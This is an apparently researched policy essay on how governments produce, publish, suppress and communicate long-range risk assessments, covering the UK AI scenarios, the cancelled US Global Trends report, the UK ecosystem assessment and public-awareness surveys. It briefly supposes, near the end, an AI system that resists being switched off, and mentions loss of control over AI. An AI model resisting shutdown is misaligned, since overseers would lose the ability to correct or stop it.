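The pace of AI progress is the hardest thing for these reports to predict, as *AI Scenarios 2030* illustrates. The Government Office for Science cites METR, a research organisation that measures the length of software task AI systems can complete about half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

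That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, so the figure doubled roughly every three months. But in an annex to the same report, the office gives a doubling time of about seven months, taken from research published in 2025. At that rate, 4 minutes would have grown to only about 39 minutes by February 2026.

The choice of rate matters for planning. A task that takes a person a working month (about 160 hours) is 3.7 doublings from the starting point of 12 hours. AI would reach it in early 2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower one. The office's middle scenarios, which it describes as a continuation of current trends, have AI completing tasks of a month or longer by 2030. At either rate, AI would do so well before then.

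A rate calculated from two points depends heavily on which two are chosen, and the trend could slow if developers run short of computing power. METR's figure covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and success half the time is not enough for most jobs. The office makes similar points and says that its high-capability scenarios are not a simple extrapolation from any one measure. Still, a department that used the annex's seven-month figure would be assuming a much slower trend than the one in the introduction.

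### How well do long-range forecasts do in general?

In *Trending Upward* (2012), an essay for *Foreign Policy* magazine, Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock criticised the *Global Trends* series for relying too much on extending present trends and for hedging its claims with words such as "could" and "may", which made their accuracy impossible to score. They wanted the intelligence council to attach probabilities to its claims and track how they turned out. They based their criticism on reading past editions, not on a statistical test.

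The British Ministry of Defence moved the other way on probabilities. It assigned them in 2010 but dropped them in 2014, saying they "could be misleading and simplistic". By 2018, after feedback, it had accepted the other half of the criticism, that following trends can give "too linear a view of the future", and had added four alternative future worlds.

An analyst who writes "likely" has a rough probability in mind. British intelligence analysts already use a published scale on which "likely" means a 55 to 75% chance. If the trend series used this scale, readers could check whether about that share of the events it called likely had happened.

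Past technology forecasts have been better than their reputation, at least in computing. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had judges assess the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). The judges rated fewer than half of all the forecasts as good and timely, but about 80% of those on computing and communications. Albright linked this success to the long, steady fall in the cost of computing.

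Military forecasters have also had some success. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory examined predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They judged the overall accuracy to be quite high.

These results are encouraging for AI forecasts that rest on steady trends in computing. They are weaker evidence that forecasters can predict what people will do with the technology, which is harder. A forecaster in 1967 could be right about cheap computers and have no idea how they would affect elections. The Ministry of Defence's claims about unrest and about who would command robot armies are predictions of this harder kind.

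Long-range political forecasts have a mixed record. Tetlock and colleagues' *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023) examines the probabilities that experts gave in 1988 and 1997 for events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also declined faster in subjects where specialists had no short-term advantage.

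Expertise can therefore help over decades, but only on some questions, and it's not clear whether AI is one of them. Like the spread of nuclear weapons, advanced AI depends on a few well-resourced organisations and on equipment that is hard to obtain. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, unlike AI. In the closest check so far, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that surveys experts and skilled forecasters, reported in 2026 that the median expert in its study was probably underestimating AI progress.

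This matters for official reports because they draw so much of their material from expert panels. If the typical expert is too cautious, adding more experts won't correct the error, but comparing experts' earlier answers with what happened might.

### If scenarios are not predictions, what counts as failure?

Publishers typically say that these assessments are not predictions. The UK Ministry of Defence stated in 2010 that its trend report "does not predict the future", and the Government Office for Science wrote in 2023 that "scenarios are not predictions".

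Publishers can fairly say that scenarios are not predictions, but their reports also include judgements about which outcomes are likely. In its 2014 edition, the Ministry of Defence said that it "does not attempt to predict the future", but also that when discussing trends it would highlight "the outcome judged to be the most likely", which is a prediction. It admitted that some of these would be wrong. Such statements can be scored. If a series had called hundreds of outcomes likely and only a fifth of them happened, it would have failed.

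A set of scenarios needs a different test. It fails if events fall outside its whole range, or if the range is so wide that it excludes almost nothing. The 2023 set has done fairly well at covering events. It included a future with powerful autonomous agents, although the office placed that breakthrough in the late 2020s and by 2026 was describing AI systems as already highly autonomous. In the AI "Wild West" scenario, authoritarian states release some of the most advanced models. This is a point in favour of writing scenarios, because the office imagined something like the rise of Chinese AI in one but named no Chinese company in its discussion of the market.

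The scenario AI Disappoints is already out of date. In it, developers spend the 2020s unable to "innovate far beyond current capabilities", meaning those of 2023, and AI still struggles with complex reasoning as 2030 approaches. The Government Office for Science no longer considers so little progress plausible, as its 2026 capability scale shows. Departments that tested their plans against the scenario after its publication had little more than a year before the office replaced it. They may still have learned something, but any plan that worked only in that scenario would now need replacing.

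Readers could judge a set of scenarios sooner if it listed in advance the signs that would point to each one. The Ministry of Defence did something similar in 2018 with "watch points", indicators that part of a future world was likely to emerge. The 2026 AI scenarios leave this largely to the user. The Government Office for Science suggests that policy teams ask how they would know which future they were heading towards, and what they would need to measure. For Take-Off, an obvious measure is the share of AI research that AI systems do without human help, since automated research sets off the rapid improvement in that scenario. But if each department chooses its own measures, one could conclude that Take-Off had begun while another was still planning for Slow Burn.

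## Who decides what is published, and when?

The government or agency behind an assessment usually decides whether the public sees it, and rarely has to explain its choice. Since 2023, American officials have cancelled one long-range assessment, and British officials have delayed one and shortened another.

### From draft to release

Who orders a report affects who can stop it. Congress passed a law requiring the American assessment of catastrophic risk, so the Secretary of Homeland Security cannot simply decide not to send it. The National Intelligence Council produced *Global Trends* on its own initiative, so the council's superiors were free to end the series.

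Classification then limits who can read the draft. In Britain, analysts in the Cabinet Office's Joint Intelligence Organisation compile intelligence assessments, which the senior officials on the Joint Intelligence Committee review and endorse. Ares, Morter and Bolton (2026) explain in a House of Commons Library briefing, *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security*, that these assessments go to ministers and senior officials and the government doesn't usually publish them. Before releasing one, officials must remove anything too sensitive for the public.

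Departments with an interest in the subject also have to clear the text. Outsiders learn little about this stage. When MPs asked the nature minister, Mary Creagh, in July 2026 how officials had produced one assessment, she cited a convention of not commenting on the "internal machinery" (Environmental Audit Committee transcript, *National security assessment and COP-17*, 2026).

A disclaimer makes clearance easier, because ministers can release a text without agreeing with it. *Frontier AI* (2023), the UK government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, carried a disclaimer that it did not represent government policy or the views of its expert review panel. This let the experts comment without endorsing the paper, but readers could not tell which parts any of them agreed with.

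Governments sometimes give up control of a report's content but still decide when it is published. The UK government says that neither governments nor industry influenced the content of the first *International AI Safety Report*. Its timetable still depended on the governments' AI summits, with an interim version for Seoul in May 2024 and the full report for Paris in February 2025.

A summit gives a report an audience and a deadline. In the week before the Bletchley summit, Britain published *Frontier AI* and a paper by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science). In that paper, GO-Science thanked over 50 experts for their help, "often with unreasonable deadlines". Without a summit, the time to publication varies widely. AISI once published a letter on the day MPs heard it read out, while the full AI scenarios took more than a year to appear.

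### The cancellation of *Global Trends*

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, stopped an edition of *Global Trends* that analysts had already drafted. She also closed the Strategic Futures Group, the team within the National Intelligence Council that wrote the series.

Her office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gave its reasons in a *Fact Sheet* on a wider reorganisation. It wrote that her team had reviewed the draft and found that it violated "professional analytic tradecraft standards", the rules on how analysts should handle evidence and uncertainty. It also accused "deep state" officials of using the group to promote a political agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". The office did not say which standards the analysts had broken or quote the draft.

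American intelligence analysis is supposed to be independent of political considerations. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, cited that principle in February 2026 when he ordered the agency to retract or substantially revise 19 reports (Stabile 2026, *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*). A draft that undercut the president's priorities would break analytic standards only if its writers had distorted the evidence to do so, and ODNI gave no example of that.

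Critics think Gabbard eliminated the Global Trends report because its findings were unwelcome. Former officials told the New York Times that the material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, denied that the series had ever pursued a political agenda. The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* adds that hardly any other intelligence product is so detached from current policy disputes, since the reports look far ahead and propose no solutions.

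Some circumstantial evidence supports the critics. Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (2025) reports that Gabbard left climate change out of her annual threat assessment in March 2025, although Dan Coats had included it as director in Trump's first term. In May she fired the council's two most senior officials. Stabile notes the firings followed a council assessment that reportedly contradicted the administration's account of links between Venezuela's government and a criminal gang. ODNI says she removed the council's former leaders for leaking classified information.

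None of this proves why Gabbard stopped this draft. Analysts did much of the work under Biden, so it may well have reflected his administration's interests. Sullivan is also not a neutral judge. Gabbard may also have seen little value in any long-range work. In the same fact sheet, ODNI told its research agency to concentrate on near-term problems instead of "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant". Saving money seems a less likely motive, because ODNI estimated savings for several of the other bodies it was cutting but not for the Strategic Futures Group.

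Gabbard could have published the draft alongside her objections and let readers judge. The CIA came closer to this with its retractions, releasing redacted versions of three of the 19 reports. Former officials who reviewed them found no sign of bias or poor analysis, according to accounts that Stabile cites.

The cancelled edition would have been the first since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and the public does not know what it contained about AI. The Center for Climate and Security (2026), an American research institute, warned that destroying the government's capacity to analyse future trends, including in AI, puts national security at risk. Reviving the series would be difficult because analysts begin each edition months before a new president takes office. For an edition to be ready in early 2029, someone in the current administration would have to rebuild the team.

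### The late release of the AI scenarios

The British AI scenarios also reached the public late, but there is no sign that anyone objected to what they said.

In October 2023, the government released the discussion paper and GO-Science's paper on future risks, which included a range of scenarios to 2030. It did not release the full scenarios report, whose cover is dated January 2024. That report contained the detailed narratives, the evidence on each uncertainty, a description of a more positive future, and advice on using the scenarios to test policies.

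The full report also contained findings from public research that the Government Office for Science had commissioned. Participants thought safety mattered more than making AI more capable, and that government and regulators were responsible for ensuring safe use and protecting jobs. They found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits. MPs and campaigners could have used these findings in 2024, when the parties were preparing for a general election.

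The UK government added the full report to its website on 28 April 2025, fifteen months after the date on the cover. It recorded the addition without explaining the delay, and nothing on the public record establishes the cause. The July 2024 election may have contributed, since British governments limit what they publish during a campaign, but those limits last only about six weeks. New ministers may also have wanted to review work they had inherited, or nobody may have treated publication as urgent.

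Officials could use the scenarios before they were published. The Government Office for Science wrote them mainly for departments and AI policy specialists, and says they have been "used widely across government". The delay mostly affected the businesses and local authorities that it hoped would also use them, because the report was more than a year old when they received it and the technology was moving fast.

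Late publication also makes it harder to give forecasters credit. DeepSeek's rise in January 2025 came after the date on the cover but before publication, so readers have to trust that nobody revised the relevant passages after the cover date. The Government Office for Science is slightly inconsistent about that date, since its 2026 edition calls the earlier work the "April 2024 report". There is no evidence of improper editing, but publishing in early 2024 would have removed the doubt.

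### The ecosystem assessment

More is known about the handling of a British assessment of a different risk, the threat that collapsing ecosystems pose to national security, because journalists and MPs kept asking about it. Creagh told MPs that she believed the work had started before Labour took office in 2024. The government planned to launch the assessment in October 2025, shortly before the COP30 climate conference. Officials had told journalists to expect a press conference at the Natural History Museum, according to an Italian newspaper report, Avvenire's *Il cambiamento climatico mette a rischio l'approvvigionamento di cibo* (2026). Downing Street then cancelled the launch. Ares and colleagues note that The Times reported that officials there had vetoed publication because they worried the assessment was too negative. The government has not confirmed this.

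Ruth Chambers of Green Alliance, an environmental think tank, then requested the assessment under freedom of information law, which lets anyone ask public bodies for documents they hold. The government published a 14-page version on 20 January 2026. CIEEM, the professional body for ecologists, reported in *Landmark national security report on biodiversity loss released with little public attention* that the government held no press briefing and that the release came during the World Economic Forum in Davos, which dominated the news.

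Three days later, The Times reported that this was a shortened version of an internal report. In March, an MP asked Creagh to publish the full text. She replied that the assessment had been on the government's website since 20 January (Parallel Parliament, *Environment Protection*, 2026). Dozens of activists also requested the longer version, but the government refused on national security grounds, and again on appeal, according to ZNetwork's *For Their Eyes Only*.

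It is still unclear whether the government would have published anything without the first request. At the Environmental Audit Committee's first hearing on the subject, its chair, Toby Perkins, said that officials had never intended the document for publication (Environmental Audit Committee, 2026). In July Andrea Ledward, a director at the environment department, told him that officials had developed the short version for the public, but conceded that the timing of its release was "directly linked" to the request. Both could be partly right, since officials may have prepared a public version for the cancelled launch and then left it unpublished until the request forced a decision.

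Nobody in government would take responsibility for the report, so MPs had no minister to answer for the decision to delay or shorten it. The Cabinet Office told the committee the report was an environment department publication and declined to send a minister. Creagh said it belonged to no single department. The Ecologist's *Biodiversity loss 'threat to security'* reported that the environment department had led the work, with help from the Ministry of Defence and the Joint Intelligence Committee.

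Even the short version of the UK government's *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security* (2026) is easier to check than the AI scenarios, because it uses the intelligence agencies' published scale of likelihood and states how confident the analysts are in each judgement. For example, the analysts see a "realistic possibility" (about 40% to just under 50%) that coral reefs in South East Asia will start to collapse from 2030. Biodiversity loss is also one of the government's chronic risks, yet the analysts wrote a reasonable worst case for it, and officials could follow that precedent for loss of control over AI.

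The assessment's method would need a clearer explanation. The assessment describes a worst case but also gives likelihoods, and readers cannot always tell whether these apply to the real world or only within the worst case.

### What the public versions leave out

ITV News' *Nature loss could cost twice as much as the financial crash* (2026) quotes extracts from the longer ecosystem report, and Ares and colleagues list passages that The Times had described. Comparing this material with the public text gives a rare view of what officials removed.

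| Subject | Public version | Longer version, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Damage, without a forecast figure | Annual GDP 12% lower by 2030 than it would otherwise have been |
| Himalayas | Water shortages | Rising tension between China, India and Pakistan, with a greater threat of nuclear war |
| Farmland | Countries compete for it | NATO drawn into conflict over land in Russia and Ukraine |
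| Northern forests | New diseases as frozen ground thaws | Anthrax, with possible mass deaths |
| Politics | Polarisation in areas short of food and water | More polarised and populist politics in Britain, and eco-terrorism |

Most of these omissions are figures, named countries or effects on British politics. Journalists probably chose the most dramatic extracts, so the rest of the report may be milder. But a Treasury official or a food company would find a figure such as a 12% loss of GDP much more useful for planning than a general warning of economic damage.

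The National Risk Register gives scores and short scenarios from a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and readers normally have no leaked text to compare it with. They cannot see the intelligence behind a score or how far the experts disagreed about it. If a risk is missing, they cannot tell whether planners thought it minor, put it on another list, or considered it too sensitive to print. A reader who had not seen the minister's written answer about DSIT's separate list could have concluded that nobody in government was assessing loss of control.

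### The case for secrecy

In a July 2026 letter to the committee, quoted by Ares and colleagues, the government denied withholding information. It said it does not disclose details of the process when doing so could undermine national security, international relations or "the integrity of assessment processes".

Protecting intelligence sources can be a good reason to withhold a passage. This seems less important for the ecosystem report, because the UK government says the assessment draws on scientific literature and expert judgement. The concern about international relations is stronger, since other governments might resent an official British warning that they could start a nuclear war. However, the press had already printed that warning by July.

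Secrecy matters more for some AI risks, because a detailed account of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or of which parts of the power grid are easiest to attack, could help attackers. Officials can usually remove the dangerous details and publish the conclusions. In 2023 the UK government's press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* said that the public discussion paper had drawn on intelligence assessments.

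An official warning might also frighten investors. A government forecast of a 12% loss of GDP could raise the cost of borrowing, and an assessment that singled out one AI company could hurt its share price. But the extract from the July letter does not mention markets, and nothing else on the record shows that they influenced the decision. Unnamed insiders gave ITV News a more political reason, which was that the government's nature policies did not reflect how severe the report's conclusions were.

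The last argument is that officials give franker advice in private. The blunter language of the longer ecosystem report is consistent with this, although editors may have softened the public version later. Privacy also lets officials explore ideas that may turn out to be wrong. One example is a disputed paper by the environment department's former "futures team". Caroline Lucas, a former leader of the Green Party, writes in The Nerve that the team produced it in 2024 to brief the next government, and that it warned of possible "catastrophic failure" in food security by the end of the decade. She says officials left it out of the handover documents after the election.

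Creagh told MPs that the paper dated from 2022, that it had never been completed or quality-assured, and that she was "not impressed". If she is right, publishing it as the government's view would have misled people, but if Lucas is right, new ministers missed a serious warning as they were setting their priorities. Releasing the paper labelled as unfinished would let outside scientists judge the analysis.

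### The case for publication

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. For example, anyone who compares the introduction of *AI Scenarios 2030* with its annex can see that they give conflicting rates of AI progress. Publication also allowed organisations that welcomed the ecosystem assessment to question its methods.

Publication also helps people outside government prepare. Hospitals, banks and power companies run many of the systems that a serious AI failure could disrupt, and they cannot test their plans against a scenario they have never seen. Ledward, an official in the department that released the ecosystem analysis, told the committee that several organisations had already built on it, which is good evidence for publication.

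Supporters of disclosure also hope it will create public pressure. Richard Nugee, a retired lieutenant general, told ITV News that people who don't understand how serious the situation is will never press the government to act. Green Alliance's *Biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security* (2026) argues that ministers should disclose national security risks of this scale to Parliament without waiting for such pressure.

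Creagh gave mixed evidence on whether the assessment led to action. She insisted that the government had not been waiting for it, and pointed to an environmental plan published in December 2025, before the assessment was released. But she also described stronger coordination across government as "one of the consequences of this report", and gave a new climate security taskforce as an example. Even if the assessment led to the taskforce, ministers could have set it up after reading the internal version. Scrutiny and preparation by others are therefore stronger reasons for publishing than prompting ministers to act.

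MPs could provide some of that scrutiny without full publication. The Environmental Audit Committee asked to read the longer report in strict confidence, which would have let its members compare the two versions while keeping sensitive details from the public. Officials refused, even though The Times and ITV had already seen the report.

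## Do the press and the public notice and believe them?

Most people in Britain have probably never heard of the National Risk Register, let alone the more specialised official reports on AI. The evidence is thin, because the best surveys cover emergencies in general and do not mention these documents by name.

### How many people have heard of them?

The Emergency Planning Society (2025), a professional body, asks about the register in a yearly survey it runs alongside a preparedness campaign. In 2024, 39% of respondents had heard of the register and 28% said they had read it.

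Both figures are probably far too high for the general public. The society promoted the survey through its campaign, and only 64 people completed it, 20 of whom worked in emergency preparedness. The society also described the register and linked to it just before asking whether people knew of it. The 39% who had heard of the register amount to 25 people. If all 20 professionals were among them, only five of the other 44 respondents had heard of it.

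The readership figure is even less reliable. In the same survey, 30% had read their local risk register but only 23% had heard of it, which is impossible if everyone answered both questions. The society may have asked only people who had heard of a register whether they had read it. In that case, the 28% who had read the national register would also be a share of those who had heard of it, not of everyone surveyed.

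*Was the UK public prepared for a pandemic?* (Stevens and Vaughan-Williams) describes a larger 2012 survey in which the polling company ICM questioned over 2,000 people. Only 12% had heard of the National Security Strategy, the document in which the government ranked the main threats to the country. The true figure may be lower, because only 4% both recognised the strategy and had said earlier in the survey that they knew of any government plan for dealing with security threats.

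The 2010 strategy put a pandemic in the top tier of threats, alongside terrorism, and estimated that one might kill between 50,000 and 750,000 people in Britain. Two years later, about one in ten respondents regarded a pandemic as a threat to the country, which placed it 18th out of 22 threats. At least half named terrorism.

The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026*, the best recent sample, covers 10,791 adults. Only 23% remembered seeing or hearing any advice in the past year on preparing for emergencies, and 14% had ever visited the government's Prepare website. More than half felt uninformed about the country's plans for a large emergency.

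By contrast, 74% knew about Emergency Alerts, the warnings the government sends to mobile phones when lives are in danger. That was up from 63% a year earlier, probably because the government sent a test alert to phones across the country in September 2025. People receive an alert without looking for it, but they have to find a long-range report themselves or hear about it from someone else.

Even people who look up official information on risks may not come across AI. The UK Government picked six "spotlight risks" for its short guide to the 2026 register: a pandemic, threats from other states, water shortages, power cuts, terrorism and flooding. The Cabinet Office questionnaire lists 15 hazards, and the closest to AI is a cyber attack on critical infrastructure. A user of the previous survey's results had suggested covering AI risk. After hearing from users, the office added food shortages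 and radiation leaks, but not AI.

Figures for online reach are a poor substitute for surveys. The Emergency Planning Society reported that its 2024 campaign reached 2.1 million people on X, based on its partners' follower counts. Its own account had 276 engagements there. In the same document, the society estimated a likely reach of 5 to 8 million impressions. Download counts for an official report would be similarly weak evidence, since many people who download a long PDF never read it.

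### What happens to the qualifications?

Journalists can bring a report to people who would never open it, but they may leave out its careful wording. The technology news site The Stack ran the headline *AI cyberattacks will wreak "existential" damage, Ministry of Defence warns* above an article that quotes a much more cautious sentence. That sentence first says that no cyber operation has yet caused death or destruction on a large scale, then that future offensive cyber actions "may well result in significant collateral damage".

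The headline writer changed "may well" to "will" and left out the reminder that nothing like this has happened so far. The quotation marks around "existential" suggest that the ministry used the word somewhere, but the quoted sentence doesn't mention AI and supports neither that word nor the certainty of "will".

The Ministry of Defence's trend series received similar treatment in 2007. That year's edition said that the middle classes "could" become a revolutionary class, and that by 2035 an information chip "could" be developed and wired to the user's brain. The Guardian's headline was *Revolution, flashmobs, and brain chips*, followed by "A grim vision of the future", and did not indicate that these were only possibilities. Richard Norton-Taylor's article did quote some of the cautious wording, so it was mainly people who read only the headline who missed the qualifications.

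Some headline writers keep the qualification, as ITV News did when it used "could" in its headline about the cost of nature loss. But "could" gives readers little idea how worried to be, and officials are partly to blame when they give journalists nothing more precise to print.

Coverage also depends on how a government releases a report. The short ecosystem assessment attracted little attention when it came out, but The Times and ITV later ran stories about the longer version. The government's refusal to publish it may have made it more newsworthy.

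Officials might worry that the public will trust them less if they give probabilities and admit uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on a national sample and one on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a subject such as immigration or global warming. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a verbal statement that it was uncertain.

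People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This suggests that a range such as the register's 5 to 25% for a pandemic would reduce trust in officials only slightly, and perhaps less than a vague verbal warning would.

The result may not carry over fully to AI. The researchers used facts about the present, such as the number of unemployed people, where the uncertainty is fairly narrow and statisticians have an established way of measuring it. A thirty-year forecast of the chance of losing control of AI might range from well under 1% to over 50%. Readers could reasonably conclude from such a wide range that nobody knows, and trust the forecasters less.

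### Why might people not believe a warning?

People who hear an official warning about AI may discount it because the danger seems far off or they have more pressing worries. They may also distrust the government, or think AI risk is film fiction or company marketing.

The evidence that people dismiss dangers simply because they are distant is fairly weak. In the Cabinet Office survey, 68% expected emergencies to become more common over the next ten years, and 69% agreed that it was important to prepare for unlikely ones. In 2012, Stevens and Vaughan-Williams found that people gave much the same answers about future threats as about current ones, ranking a pandemic low in both cases.

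However, ten years is a short horizon for these reports, and people can agree that preparation is important without doing any. Sam Wise, a strategist at the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi, told a House of Lords inquiry that people respond readily once a crisis is under way, and that the hard part is getting them to prepare when there is nothing to see (National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026)). Long-range reports have to persuade people at that earlier stage.

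A survey by Bournemouth University (2025) and a start-up that works on household resilience is only weak evidence that nearer worries matter more to people. Accidents at home came top of the hazards that the 931 respondents thought most likely to affect them, at 35%, against 5% for war and 4% for terrorism. The university saw a disconnect between these priorities and the government's. But the question was about likelihood, and an accident at home is more likely than a terrorist attack, so people could answer that way and still want the government to concentrate on terrorism.

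Public expectations can also change quickly. In the Cabinet Office survey, the share of people who thought war was likely to affect their local area within two years rose from 19% in 2025 to 28% in 2026, the largest increase for any hazard. Most other figures hardly changed. This is more consistent with people following the news than with a fixed inability to think about large dangers.

Verian's *National resilience* argues that recent events and news coverage distort people's judgements of risk. Its poll found that 43% of people expected a military conflict, such as an attack on a NATO ally, within two years, while only 20% thought another major health crisis was likely within five. Verian contrasts this with the register, which rates a health crisis as at least as likely as most of the other crises in the poll.

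Verian has a point about how people rank the risks. But the register's range for a pandemic only goes up to 25%, which is not "likely" in the ordinary sense. The 80% who didn't call a pandemic likely may have been closer to the official view than Verian suggests.

Some AI researchers also worry that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then rated their concern about different risks.

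The headlines about catastrophic risks made participants more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more throughout. Worrying about one AI risk therefore doesn't seem to reduce worry about another, at least in the few minutes after reading a headline. The experiments can't show whether ministers who concentrate on extinction would neglect bias, because money and parliamentary time are limited in a way that worry is not.

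### Distrust, fiction and marketing

In a Young Foundation survey of 2,000 adults, 52% said they would not trust the government to be open about what it was doing in a crisis, according to Civil Service World's *Survey shows low public confidence in government's crisis capabilities*.

Wise gave the Lords more dramatic figures, from research by the company Early Studies. The share of people who thought the government's messages were genuinely meant to keep them safe had fallen from about 52% to 31%, while the share who thought the government was trying to protect itself from blame had risen from 43% to 57%. Confidence that the country would respond well to a serious crisis had dropped from about 65% in 2019 to 28%. In the session, neither Wise nor the company's co-founder gave a sample size or explained how the earlier figures were obtained, so these figures are weaker evidence than the Cabinet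 Office's.

What people distrust also matters. Someone who thinks officials are trying to avoid blame may still believe the danger is real, since fear of blame is a good reason to issue a warning. Someone who expects officials to hide things may suspect that the truth is worse than what they publish. Low trust could therefore make people more alarmed about AI, but it would probably make them less willing to follow official advice.

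False alarms are a more direct cause of disbelief. In focus groups that Stevens and Vaughan-Williams ran in six cities, participants remembered the government's hand-washing advice during the 2009 swine flu outbreak as a waste of time, and one called the episode a "cry wolf situation". That experience made them less likely to believe the next official warning, and Covid-19 arrived eight years after the survey.

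AI warnings could suffer in the same way. If officials give a date for a disaster and it passes quietly, people will remember.

Researchers could measure how much the source of an AI warning matters by giving matched groups the same warning, attributed to a government for one group and to a university or an AI company for another. None of the surveys described here did this. General distrust of government is a poor guide to the source's effect, because people may distrust the alternatives too.

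Some evidence supports the idea that people dismiss AI risk as science fiction, but the fiction may also help to spread the warning. In *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal reported a survey of the British public in which a quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots. The survey also covered eight stories about AI, most of which caused more concern than excitement. The idea that AI would become more powerful than people was among the best known, and it was familiar and worrying to people before it appeared in any official report.

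That survey predates ChatGPT, and people can be anxious about a story without thinking it will come true. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are better evidence. A few headlines made participants more concerned about AI catastrophe, which should not have happened if they treated it as pure fiction.

The suspicion of marketing has a more specific basis, which is that AI companies sell the systems they describe as dangerous, and saying that a product could be catastrophically powerful also means saying that it is powerful. Official reports sometimes use the companies' evidence, as the Government Office for Science did with Anthropic's finding on misuse, and this might lead a sceptical reader to discount the official warning. But such findings can also harm a company, because they invite regulation and may delay a product. Independent tests, such as those by AISI, answer the suspicion better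 than asking the public to trust the companies.

### Worried about AI, but about other things first

Polls that ask people directly about AI find a lot of concern. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025, half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that 72% of the public would feel more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation.

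These questions mention AI and ask people to react to it. An open question, in which people name their own worries, gives a better idea of how much of a priority AI is for them. Nancy Hey of the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, described early results from the latest World Risk Poll to the National Resilience Committee. War was the fourth most common answer, behind road accidents, health and the economy, and only about 7% of people named it. AI was not in the top four, so at most about 7% can have named it.

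Someone can honestly say they are worried about AI when asked and still not think of it unprompted. A person who supports AI regulation may vote based on hospital waiting times or food prices instead, which affects how much ministers stand to gain by acting.

The risk poll is still only a rough guide to voting. People answer a question about risk by thinking of their own safety, but they may vote on immigration or taxes, which few would describe as risks to themselves. AI could also affect the vote of someone who lost a job to automation but tells a pollster that the economy is the main issue. Pollsters could test AI's effect on voting better by asking people to rank it against other election issues, then checking whether a candidate's position on AI changed their vote.

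### Ignored, or never seen?

Most people have probably not seen most of these reports, which undercuts the claim that the public ignores official warnings. Even in the Emergency Planning Society's unusually interested sample, most people had not heard of the National Risk Register. The public also says it wants to know more. In the Cabinet Office survey, 84% thought it was important for the government to share its plans for large emergencies.

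People who see official advice often say they act on it. Among those who recalled seeing advice on emergencies and where they had seen it, 56% said they had acted on it, as did 74% of visitors to the Prepare website. These people are not typical, because someone who looks up a government website on emergencies is already interested. People also tend to exaggerate how well they have behaved.

The change between the two Cabinet Office surveys suggests that reaching more people would achieve less than those percentages imply. The share of adults who recalled advice rose from 19% in 2025 to 23% in 2026, but the share of them who acted on it fell from 63% to 56%. The share of all adults who acted on advice therefore rose only from roughly 12% to 13%. One likely reason is that the extra people reached were less interested than those already paying attention. The advice had also changed, and nearly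 a third of those who recalled any in 2026 said it was about war, which a household can do less to prepare for than a power cut.

Some people do avoid the subject. In the same survey, 19% said that finding emergencies stressful or worrying to think about might stop them from preparing further, while 23% cited not knowing enough about what to do and 29% cited not having the money.

Not knowing what to do is a much bigger problem with warnings about AI. A household can respond to a flood warning by moving valuables upstairs, but it can do almost nothing about an AI system that resists being switched off. An individual's main options are political, such as writing to an MP or voting for a candidate who takes the risk seriously. People therefore have little reason to remember a report that describes the danger but doesn't mention any decision the government has to make.

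## Why do ministers, legislators and officials discount them?

A minister who hears a warning about AI can fund research, change the law or negotiate a treaty. But ministers, legislators and officials often discount long-range warnings, giving them less weight than their authors do. Some of this is sensible, since the warnings may be wrong. Researchers have also blamed voters who don't reward prevention, confusion over who is responsible for a risk, the large number of warnings, and goals that compete with safety. Most of their evidence comes from floods, pandemics and surprise attacks, so applying it to AI requires some care.

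### Do voters reward prevention?

The best-known evidence on voters comes from the United States. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched federal disaster spending with county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They estimated how spending in the three years before an election affected the vote for the president's party, treating relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, separately from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings.

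Healy and Malhotra found that disaster relief won votes, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. They separately calculated that, for a 1% rise in relief across the whole country, each extra vote cost roughly $27,000.

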